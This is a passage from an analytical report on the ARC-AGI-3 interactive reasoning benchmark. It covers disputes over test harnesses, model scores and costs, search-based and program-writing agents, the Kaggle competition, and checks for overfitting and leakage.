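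The result for bp35 partly supports this. Few people finish that game either, but most complete at least six of its nine levels, while Opus 4.6's score of 0.0% means it almost certainly didn't complete even the first. The model's failure therefore can't be explained by how hard the game is for people.

However, the tr87 result counts against ARC Prize's own setup. The same model went from 0% to almost full marks with the harness, so the first score was a poor measure of whether it could work out that game. The harness's tools for reading files, searching text and running commands are also standard for a coding agent. Two games are too few to tell whether the harness suited tr87 in particular, or whether it helps with most games and Opus 4.6 was unable to understand bp35. A run on all 55 semi-private games would have helped to decide between these explanations.

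### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI challenged the official setup on 29 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*, yet it had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found that it reasoned at length about each action but made little progress. OpenAI blamed the harness for deleting the model's private reasoning after each action and dropping old messages once the history was full.

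OpenAI then built its own version, which keeps the model's reasoning and turns on compaction. OpenAI also uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

| | Official harness | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Deleted after each action | Kept |
| When the history is full | Drops the oldest messages | Summarises the history |
| Limit on the history | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
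| Score on the 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

OpenAI's version also used about a sixth as many output tokens. With its reasoning kept, the model spent less time thinking before each action because it didn't have to interpret the game from scratch. It also followed more consistent strategies. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

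This is strong evidence that the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, because both scores come from the same model on the same games. Scores on public games are weak evidence of a model's ability because developers can train on them, but any such training would have helped in both runs.

The score depends on the square of the number of actions, so using 41% fewer actions on levels the model already finishes can roughly triple its score on them. The higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model solved three times as many levels. Extra levels also contributed, since the model went from one level to six in one game.

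OpenAI reports the effect of the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A tester could find out by running the model with neither setting, with each one alone and with both. Short games would be a useful check, because compaction has no effect until the history is full, whereas keeping the reasoning could help from the second turn.

OpenAI also used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This fits the rough upper limit of 67% calculated above for five of those games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the two settings, which by this estimate is about 10 points below the average tester, rather than 60 points below "human level" as the score alone might suggest.

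The result also led to a misleading comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the harder semi-private ones. If the two settings had also multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, it would have been about 22%, still below Opus 5's. This is a rough guess, but OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that its model was ahead.

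### How ARC Prize changed its rules

Around 1 June, before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize rewrote its brief launch prompt to invite the model to pass information forward with its action, and to explain that the harness carries out the last action the model mentions. The old prompt would have disadvantaged a model that hadn't inferred that its notes were its only lasting memory. Scores from before and after the change therefore aren't strictly comparable, though a clearer prompt can hardly explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

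The same posts, collected in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, report that testing Opus 4.8 cost more than the $10,000 limit and announce a fixed maximum for each game. By September, ARC Prize was spending over $48,000 on one run, so it must have raised or waived the overall limit.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, told OpenAI in reply that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder. He accepts general settings that a company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. Companies would then run their models under different conditions. Chollet called this a potential parity problem but considered it acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

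The dispute also concerned whether the old test conditions had been equal. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, Opus 5 may have kept more of its memory than GPT-5.6 Sol, and part of Opus 5's lead in July would come from the setup.

ARC Prize published the results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced that it would report scores from both harnesses from then on, each clearly labelled. It kept a common test for all companies but no longer treated one score as enough to describe a model.

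Chollet's rule leaves some cases unclear. It allows a company's compaction feature because customers use it for all kinds of work. People also use file search and Python scripts for all kinds of work, but the Duke harness combined such tools in a way designed for these games. The rule depends on why someone built the software as well as on what it does, and the purpose can be hard to check from outside.

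### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. These are the scores and costs for the four highest:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
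| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 24 points from medium to max effort, while the cost fell by almost half. More reasoning makes each reply longer, but ARC Prize explains that Astra needed fewer actions at higher settings, so the harness made fewer requests, each of which includes a long history.

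The cut-off makes this effect stronger. Suppose a game has six levels and people typically need 20 actions for each. A model that never solves the first level makes 100 requests before ARC Prize stops it, while one that finishes all six at human pace makes 120, only 20% more. A model that finishes several levels slowly before getting stuck can easily use more requests than one that wins.

In the Provider Adapter, the effort level made little difference. Cost fell by only 10% from medium to max, and scores showed no trend. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so the range of scores, from 98.4% to 99.9%, is smaller than the value of one game. The headline score of 99.9% is the best of several nearly equal runs.

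The gap between the harnesses shrinks from 60 points at medium effort to 36 at max. This may be because extra reasoning partly makes up for missing memory. A model that thinks longer at each turn has a better chance of recovering what it knew before, and perhaps also writes better notes.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site The Next Web (TNW), reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". If the model produced no private reasoning, the adapter had little to preserve, so its advantage must have come mainly from something else, such as compaction keeping a better record of the game. But "none" may not remove all reasoning, because a model can still think in the text of its replies, and outsiders cannot inspect the adapter's stored state. Four runs like those proposed for GPT-5.6 Sol would be informative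 here too.

TNW also compares efficiency in the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses. Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter and was about 3.66 times as fast. This comparison leaves out the games that Astra solved only in the adapter, where memory probably mattered most.

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't specify in its summary which harness this figure describes. Under the scoring rules, even if the other 4% were all final levels, which carry the most weight, and Astra scored nothing on them, it would lose only about 8 points. A score of 62.7% is far too low for that, so if the figure covers all levels, it must describe the Provider Adapter.

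The "median person" is the RHAE baseline, which excludes everyone who failed the level, so beating it on nearly every level is better than an average player could do. The figure doesn't show how large Astra's lead was on each level.

Astra is still expensive to run. The cheapest run in the table cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers what works out to about $13 to $16 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

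ARC Prize also found that Astra kept track of what it learned by writing the rules of a game as logical statements and inventing its own shorthand for the current state. For instance, the made-up line "P(12,30); L: x−4; wall x=40" could record where the player is, what the left key does and where a wall stands. That takes perhaps 20 tokens, compared with 4,096 for a frame. It is also a world model in the sense used here, because the agent can use it to predict what a key will do before pressing it. Such notes should be especially useful in the Standard harness, where the model can carry nothing else forward.

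### Which score to quote

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, puts the Standard score first. Both scores are accurate, but many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the older common setup. TNW acknowledges that its own coverage made this comparison.

Comparing 7.8% with 62.7% is fairer, since neither run used the Provider Adapter. On that basis, Astra scored eight times as much as its predecessor, and changing the harness added another 36 points at max effort. Better memory alone wouldn't have brought GPT-5.6 Sol close to Astra's result, because it reached only 38.3% on easier games even when its reasoning was kept. TNW's title therefore overstates the case, since much of the 99.9% does come from the model.

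### What each harness measures

The Standard harness tests whether a model can learn a game and also write down what it has learned. Writing useful notes is a real skill, and researchers can compare the notes with the true rules. But a model with a low score may have failed to find the rules, or it may have found them and then lost them. A low Standard score therefore does not prove that a model can't infer hidden rules.

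The Provider Adapter tests a model together with its company's memory system. OpenAI argues that this is the right thing to measure because it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. The comparison with people also supports this, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next.

However, a company's memory system is software that people wrote, and one company's may be better than another's. If two models have different Provider Adapter scores, the difference could come from the models or from the memory systems. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the matter, since its article ends by recommending its newer interface to developers.

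The choice of harness changes which model comes first. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. In runs that probably all used the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra leads, and all three models are within 2.5 points of one another. The Standard scores are much further apart, but they don't show whether Fable 5.2 is better at finding rules or at taking notes.

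## Building agents that search for or write down the rules

An agent can search for hidden rules by trying actions and remembering which ones made progress. It can also write its theory of the rules as a program and use that program to plan. The winners of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition used search, while most of the strongest purpose-built agents of 2026 write programs.

### Informed search

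ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025 and tested agents on three private games. StochasticGoose, which won with 12.58%, came from a team called Tufa Labs. It uses a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that processes images, in a simple loop:

1. The network looks at the current frame and predicts which actions will change it.
2. The agent picks an action partly at random, favouring those that the network expects to have an effect.
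3. The agent checks whether the frame changed, and the network learns from the result.

This can save many attempts. Suppose a level needs three particular clicks in a row, and only 20 of the 4,096 cells respond to clicks. An agent clicking at random gets the sequence right about once in 69 billion tries. An agent that has learned to click only on responsive cells gets it right about once in $20^3 = 8{,}000$ tries, even if it hasn't learned what any of the clicks do.

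Blind Squirrel, which scored 6.71%, builds a graph of the frames it has seen and the actions it took, much as ARC Prize's validation software maps the states of a level. According to ARC Prize, the agent drops actions that leave the frame unchanged or lead in a loop. Whenever it finishes a level, it works backwards to label each frame with its distance from the end. It then trains a small image network on these labels to rank the actions in later frames.

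Both agents can advance without a general model of the rules because they need only one working sequence of actions to finish a level. The graph records the result of each action tried but not the reason for it, so it can't predict the result of an untried action. Blind Squirrel's ranking network can apply some experience to new frames, but only to estimate which actions are promising.

These agents need a huge number of actions. StochasticGoose took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, and another graph-building entry, Explore It Till You Solve It, took 278,158 to complete 12. These two entries and Blind Squirrel needed between 8,000 and 23,000 actions per completed level, while the human baselines for the 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games average 94. The games differ, but agents this slow would rarely finish a level before ARC Prize's current cut-off of five times the human median.

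Searching by frame changes also works poorly when those changes are a poor guide to progress. The public game tu93 has a bar that shrinks as the player uses up moves. If such a bar changes with nearly every action, the network learns that nearly every action has an effect, unless the designer tells it to ignore the bar. The network can also learn that an important action does nothing if the action has no visible effect at first.

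### A wall that needs three presses

A small constructed world shows this problem. A row of five cells contains a grey player in cell 1, a brown wall in cell 4 and a gold cell at the end. The agent has two actions. "Right" moves the player one cell unless the wall is in the way, and "Press" seems to do nothing. The agent tries both:

| Step | Action | Player's cell | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1 | There |
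| 1 | Press | 1 | There |
| 2 | Right | 2 | There |
| 3 | Press | 2 | There |
| 4 | Press | 2 | Gone |

The frames after steps 2 and 3 are identical, and the agent pressed the same key in both, but the wall disappeared only the second time.

Neither search method suits this world. After the first press, a network like StochasticGoose's starts to favour Right over Press, although only presses can remove the wall. An agent that discards actions with no visible effect, as Blind Squirrel does, may never press often enough to remove it. A graph of frames can't represent what happened, because one node would need two arrows for the same action.

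### Writing the rules as a program

A program-writing agent handles the same history in five steps:

1. It finds the objects and decides which variables describe them. Here they are the player's position and whether the wall is there.
2. It proposes an update rule for each action. Right moves the player unless a wall blocks it, and Press does nothing.
3. It replays the recorded actions in the program and compares each predicted frame with the real one. Steps 1 to 3 match, but at step 4 the program still shows a wall.
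4. It repairs the program at this first mismatch and replays the history from the start.
5. Once the program fits, it searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Changing the program so that Press removes the wall when the player is in cell 2 makes it remove the wall at step 3, one step too early. No rule that uses only the previous frame and the current action can work. Such a rule is a function $f$ with $o_t = f(o_{t-1}, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is the frame after step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action at that step. Since $o_2 = o_3$ and $a_3 = a_4$, $f$ would give the same frame at steps 3 and 4, but those frames differ.

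In a deterministic world, the program therefore needs a variable that the grid doesn't show. A counter is enough:

```
Start:  player = 1, wall = True, presses = 0
Right:  if the next cell is not a wall, player = player + 1
Press:  presses = presses + 1
        if presses == 3, wall = False
```

This version reproduces all four steps. If the agent guesses that the gold cell is the goal, a search from the current state finds a plan of three moves to the right.

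The program could still be wrong, because another program, in which the wall disappears at step 4 whatever the agent does, fits the same history. Suppose the next level has the same layout. If presses count, the agent needs three presses and four moves, and it can make the presses at any time before it reaches the wall. If it makes them first, it can test its theory without taking extra steps. The wall should disappear at step 3 if presses count, and at step 4 if steps count.

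The agent must also carry the counter forward from the start of the level, because it can't read the counter off the current frame. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, describe an agent that does this by replaying the level's whole history before it plans. They also show how an agent can narrow down a real hidden number. The bar in tu93 has 64 cells and shows what is left of a budget of $M$ moves. After $n$ moves the number of lit cells is

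$$p_n = \text{round}\left(\frac{64\,(M-n)}{M}\right)$$

The true budget is 50. After one move, 63 cells are lit, which fits any budget from 43 to 127. After two moves, 61 are lit, which narrows the range to 43 to 51.

An agent that searches inside its program can also discover that a rule is wrong before using any actions to test it. On level 6 of the game ka59, every piston in Tycho's program pushed downwards. Tycho searched all 6,888 states reachable under this rule and found no way to win. Since the level must have a solution, the agent guessed that pistons push away from the surface they are fixed to. The first step of its new plan showed the pistons facing the way it had predicted, and a later step confirmed that one of them carries objects upwards. It finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

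### Where the method came from

Das and colleagues (2023) synthesised programs from observations, using Autumn, the language in which the AutumnBench worlds are written. When visible state couldn't explain what happened, their method added a hidden automaton, a small machine with a few internal states. The press counter is an automaton of this kind. The method can find only rules that Autumn can express.

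WorldCoder (2024) has a language model write the program in Python, which can express far more. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes WorldCoder as an agent that builds its program from interaction, revises it when it conflicts with the recorded transitions, and plans with it. This method suits deterministic worlds, but in a random world even the true rules can't reproduce every recorded transition.

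PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs, called experts, into one model. According to Lehmann and colleagues, this extends the approach to random worlds and to worlds that aren't grids, even with little data. Writing these programs can still waste effort if the agent could have solved the problem without them, and none of these three systems was designed to decide when a program is worth writing.

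### The 2026 systems on the public games

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, templates for a game program, a checker and a planner. The agent wrote the rules itself. A plan executor ran each plan in the program and the real game side by side, and stopped at the first frame where the two differed. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved eight and scored 41.29%.

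Scores on the public set rose to nearly 100% within three months. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema separates state grounding, which turns the grid into objects, variables and relations, from mechanism discovery, which finds a program that describes how they change. It scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

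Both scores come from rerunning weak games and keeping the better result. Opus 4.8 played first, and Fable 5 replayed every game on which Opus scored below 80. The GPT-5.6 Sol run followed the same rule, with the replays at a higher reasoning setting. This raises the score even if the second agent is no more capable than the first. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. It averages 80 with one attempt per game, but 96 if it gets another attempt after each failure. Schema's scores therefore aren't comparable with scores from one attempt per game.

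NVIDIA (2026) reports that its system AVO reached 100% on the public set with Claude Opus 5. AVO is a general coding agent that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. It has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. To play ARC-AGI-3, it needed only new tools for the game and a new way of measuring success.

NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but that figure matches Opus 5's verified score of 30.16% on the harder semi-private set. In ARC Prize's common setup, Opus 4.8 scored 3.2 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.7 times as high. If the smaller ratio held for Opus 5, its baseline on the public games would have been about 50%. AVO probably raised the score a lot, but by less than the 70 points in NVIDIA's comparison.

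PRO-LONG, by Fox and colleagues, doesn't require a program at all. Like the Duke harness, it gives the agent a log to search, which holds every observation, action and result. These are the main public-set results:

| System | Model | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's first agent | GPT-5.5 | 58.12% | One per game |
| Schema | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Weak games rerun |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | Weak games rerun |
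| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 94.6% | One per game |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 97.4% | Some games rerun |
| Tycho | Opus 5 | 100% | One per game |
| AVO | Opus 5 | 100% | Not stated |

The developers measured these scores themselves. ARC Prize lists several such systems on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with a warning that it cannot verify self-reported results.

### Which part of the agent matters

The systems in the table differ in so many ways that their scores don't show whether writing a program helps. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* tests this directly, by adding one requirement at a time to the same coding agent:

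- The text version keeps a description of the rules in words.
- The program version must also maintain a program of the game and a planner.
- The simplification version also gets repeated prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The replay version also gets fixed templates and a checker. The checker replays every recorded attempt and demands a match in all 4,096 cells.

All four versions can run Python whenever they like. Their average scores on the 25 public games were:

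| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, and simplifying the program then raised it in three. Simplification plausibly helps because a program that merely lists what happened at each step passes any replay check but predicts nothing new. The full replay version scored highest in all four settings, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version.

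Each cell comes from one run, so small differences may be due to chance. In the bottom row, the replay version scored only 4.8% on the game r11l, while the simplification version scored 100%. That game alone shifts the average by 3.8 points, more than the gap between replay and text. The replay version also received templates and tools that the others lacked, so its lead doesn't show the effect of checking alone.

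The model and its reasoning effort mattered more. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4% in the top row to 72.5% in the bottom row. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, both the text and replay versions completed all 183 levels. The replay version took fewer actions than the text version (7,758 versus 10,111) but used over three times as many tokens.

Lehmann and colleagues asked who should write the program, and when. They ran Tycho with Claude Opus 4.8 under four policies:

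| Who writes the program | Score | Tested predictions that matched the next frame | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1% | – | $6,110 |
| The agent that plays | 85.4% | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| A helper, when the player asks | 88.5% | 16.2% | About $6,510 |
| A helper, whenever a check fails | 83.1% | 88.1% | About $9,020 |

The automatic repairs produced by far the most accurate programs but the lowest score of the three program-writing policies. Differences among those three could easily depend on the choice of games. Even so, the results show that accurate predictions don't guarantee good play.

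One reason is that a program can have the right mechanics and the wrong goal. In the game sk48, the helper wrote a simulator that reproduced everything the agent had seen, but the agent had never seen a win, so it guessed several goals from the pictures on the screen. The simulator produced a long plan for each goal, but after 314 actions the agent hadn't finished any level. The mistake was about the goal rather than how objects move, so better replay checks couldn't have caught it.

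Most of the improvement over ARC Prize's setup came without a program. Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% on the same 25 games in that setup and 79.1% in Tycho without a program. That version of Tycho still had an exact record of every frame, lasting notes, Python and a much larger budget. PRO-LONG's 94.6% also suggests that a searchable history matters more than a formal model. The Strands Agents developers, who built their toolkit on PRO-LONG, report that the log-based approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised system with similar scores.

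However, an agent with a searchable log may write a program anyway. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and found that the model built its own tools for each game. In tu93, it started with a maze solver, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. When it has no code tools, the model keeps similar rules in its symbolic notes.

By November 2026, the choice of policy hardly affected whether agents won. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models and three runs per policy, and every combination of model and policy averaged at least 98.7% on the public games. Programs still saved some actions. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 7,014 actions on average without a program and 6,277 with automatic repairs, but the cost rose from $49 to $335, an increase of about 39 cents for each action saved.

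The newer Claude models almost never wrote a formal game program unless Tycho required it. In twelve runs where they could choose, they called the helper once. But forcing repairs on Claude Fable 5.2 cut its actions by 12% to 14%. Letting a model skip the program therefore doesn't always minimize its actions, though skipping may be sensible if saving compute matters more than saving actions.

### The offline competition

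The public-set systems can call the largest commercial models. Agents in the 2026 Kaggle competition must run offline on limited hardware, so they use smaller open models. Their final score comes from private games.

Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, moved from search to writing code with its agent the Duck, which won the competition's first milestone prize in June. ARC Prize describes the Duck as a 27-billion-parameter model that writes and runs Python to examine the game and choose its actions. It can receive the board as an image, as text or in enlarged parts. When its history gets too long, it drops the oldest messages.

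The other two milestone winners, Reki and forge, show a model pictures of the board and ask it for the next action. Reki also uses hand-written rules for some of its clicks, which favour small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons and rule out types of object that never respond. These rules save actions in ordinary games, but they would mislead the agent if the cell that mattered looked like plain floor.

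Adding hand-made tools and features didn't always help. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with specially crafted tools than when it improvised. The forge framework can generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had all the extra features switched off.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that reached 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. Its agents test theories with short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files, so discoveries aren't lost when the conversation gets too long. The system doesn't train on the test games or use a learned exploration policy like StochasticGoose's.

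Much of the work went into making a large model run on one graphics card within a nine-hour limit. The full model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, or 66 gigabytes at three bits each. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised parts, called experts, and stored the remaining experts at three bits per parameter. After six hours, one version also switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together rather than to any single component.

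Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, ahead of a competitor called Fields Model, according to a news report in Paktechstan. Frieder's higher figure doesn't conflict with this result because it comes from the leaderboard Kaggle shows during the competition. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

### Actions, computing and random worlds

The preview entries and the two versions of Rodionov's agent give a rough comparison of the approaches:

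| | Informed search | Text and occasional code | Program with replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per completed level | 8,000 to 23,000 | 55 | 42 |
| Computing | A small image network, or none | 31 million price-weighted tokens | 103 million price-weighted tokens |
| Supplied by the designer | What counts as progress or a useful click | General instructions | Program templates, checker and planning tools |
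| In a random world | A graph needs several arrows per action | Notes can record how often each result occurs | An exact check rejects even the true rules |

The action counts for search come from the private preview games, and the other counts come from GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set. The difference in games is far too small to explain the gap, but much of the gap also comes from using a modern language model.

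Dollar costs are harder to compare. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists Rodionov's 99.0% run at $400. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that the same tokens would cost about $2,700 at list prices, and over $13,000 for a user whose requests reused less stored input. Costs also change quickly. Tycho's perfect run with Opus 5 cost $2,986 in July, while GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same score for about $35 in November.

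The rules in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so these scores don't measure how well the agents would cope with randomness. In the treasure hunt, a checker that requires exact matches would reject the correct program almost at once because of the flickering bar.

The agent might then respond as it did to the wall, by adding hidden variables until the program fits. A program with a step counter and a list of the bar's recorded lengths can reproduce any history of flickering, but it can't predict the next flicker.

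A better checker would add the program's length in bits to the total surprise of the observations under that program, also in bits, and choose the program with the smaller sum. This is the minimum description length principle, which Rodionov's simplification prompts imitate without calculating the sum. Suppose there are 30 flickers, and each has one of three equally likely lengths. Under a program that treats the lengths as random, the total surprise is $30 \times \log_2 3 \approx 48$ bits. A program that lists the lengths reduces the surprise to zero, but the list takes about 48 bits to store and the program also needs code to read it, so the first program has the smaller sum. In the wall world, including the counter makes the program only a few bits longer, so if the same rule explains several levels, the reduction in surprise soon exceeds the added length.

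## Checking for overfitting and judging what a high score shows

When scores approach 100%, it matters how much an agent learned during the test and how much it knew beforehand. Overfitting means doing well on a test through preparation that doesn't carry over to new cases.

### What an agent can bring to the test

An agent may already have the winning moves, tools that suit games its developers know, or practice on many similar games. A tester can tell these apart by moving step by step away from the known games:

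| What the agent brings | New level of a known game | New game in the same format | Different kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning moves | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tools tuned to known games | Often works | Often fails | Often fails |
| Practice on lookalike games | Works | Often works | May fail |
| General skill at finding rules | Works | Works | Works |

*ARC-AGI-3* uses "task-specific overfitting" for leaked answers and tuning, and "domain-specific overfitting" for practicing on similar tasks or using tools with built-in strategies for the format.

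ARC Prize's replay program scores 100% on every public game by repeating human players' moves, so its score comes entirely from leaked answers. Changing the player's starting cell would usually make it fail.

Tuning is harder to spot because developers may do it without meaning to. Someone who improves a prompt after watching 25 games has fitted it to those games, even if the prompt names none of them. ARC Prize suspected that the Duke harness was tuned this way, and the near-perfect public scores of systems such as Schema and AVO could also come from such tuning. The games may also have been in the model's training data. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public set, so *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* treats the model's complete wins as evidence about that set only.

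Training on similar tasks can raise a model's score even if nobody has seen the private tasks. A developer asks a model to invent tasks in the test's format and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. After millions of tasks, a private task will usually resemble one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

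The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained arrays of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or its colour code. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the code in ARC's own pictures. Matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right only once in 90 tries, so Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC data. But the model could have learned the code from public discussions of ARC without being trained on imitation tasks, and the excerpt doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

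### What private games protect against

Of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 environments, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. That is more than four private environments for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, which gave developers many examples to imitate. The private ARC-AGI-3 environments are also harder, and by design, their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. ARC Prize leaves scores on the public environments off its official leaderboard.

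These measures defeat replay and make tuning less useful. They also allow a rough check for overfitting, because a model that had mainly memorised the public games would do much worse on the private ones. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, give public scores for two recent models in the Standard harness, which can be set beside the older figures:

| Model | Public | Semi-private | Ratio |
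|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8% | 1.5% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.78% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 30.16% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 62.7% | 1.1 |

Opus 5's public score is lower than the 50% that the previous section estimated from the older models' ratios. The ratio has fallen steadily, so memorising the public games can't explain most of the progress. Some gap between public and private scores would remain even without overfitting, because the private games are harder.

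The semi-private set can leak during a test because the frames pass through the servers of the model's developer. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this risk as small, but it grows as models improve. A model that never gets past level 1 receives no frames from later levels, which carry most of the scoring weight, while a run that scores 99.9% sends nearly complete winning games through those servers. There is no evidence that any company has trained on such records, but leakage is a greater concern for a score from November 2026 than for one from March.

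Only a few partners receive the fully private games, and competition entries run without network access. A team can still submit repeatedly and report its best result. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a case in which nine runs averaged 29.4 and the best scored 34.38, so choosing the best run added about five points.

Warrier and colleagues keep some AutumnBench problems private, so nobody can train on the answers. But if a private problem uses a published world, that world's rules are already public. The results tables also don't separate public from private problems, so readers can't check for overfitting by comparing scores on the two groups.

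None of these defences rules out training on similar games. The format and design rules of ARC-AGI-3 are public, and AutoEnv's usable worlds cost roughly $11 each. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 90,000 worlds. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* showed that such training can help even on families of problems the model wasn't trained on.

That last result makes it hard to dismiss such training as cheating. A model that gets better at unfamiliar problems has learned something general, and many of ARC Prize's human testers had presumably already played video games. Measuring how general the skill is requires a different format, such as AutumnBench's questions or the text games in DiG-bench.

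### Winning without knowing the rules

An agent with no preparation can still win without understanding the game, because it needs only the rules that matter on its winning path. In the wall world from the previous section, a wall blocks the way to the goal until the third press of a key. Suppose an agent presses the key three times, moves right four times and wins in seven actions, the fewest possible, but has concluded that the wall disappears at step 3 whatever the player does. On this path, the wrong rule predicts the same frames as the right one.

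Questions like AutumnBench's would expose the mistake:

- In a masked-frame problem, the recorded actions are Press, Right, Right. The agent picks the picture without a wall, but the player has pressed only once, so the wall is still there.
- In a change-detection problem, the agent makes the same three moves and sees a wall where it expected none. It marks step 3 as the change, and scores zero if the real change comes after step 4.

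An agent with the right rule may also know little about the rest of the world. For example, a fourth press might bring the wall back, but an agent that wins in seven actions won't find out. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that succeed at many different goals, and each level has only one goal.

Aioanei and colleagues found a real case of this in the game ls20, where the player has to make a key match a figure on the goal. Stepping on a white plus turns the key. In one play, a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next believed it had collected the plus. The goal would open under either this belief or the true rule, so reaching it couldn't show which was correct. The model corrected itself nine replies after the key first matched.

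In 9 of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal. This used extra actions but gave the player another look at what the plus does. These players may have had other reasons or made a mistake. An agent that ran the same experiment would get a lower RHAE score unless it saved actions later.

The researchers also had AI readers with access to the games' source code examine 50 plays that ended on an unfinished level. The model had stated a rule in all 50. In 11 plays it tested the rule before relying on it, in 25 it tested the rule partly, and in 14 it didn't test it. In the game cd82, for example, it treated winning a level as proof of its whole table of how paint pours, although the winning plan never poured to the left. The exact counts are unreliable, because when readers reread 32 of the plays without seeing the first verdicts, they found a test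 in 21, compared with 8 the first time.

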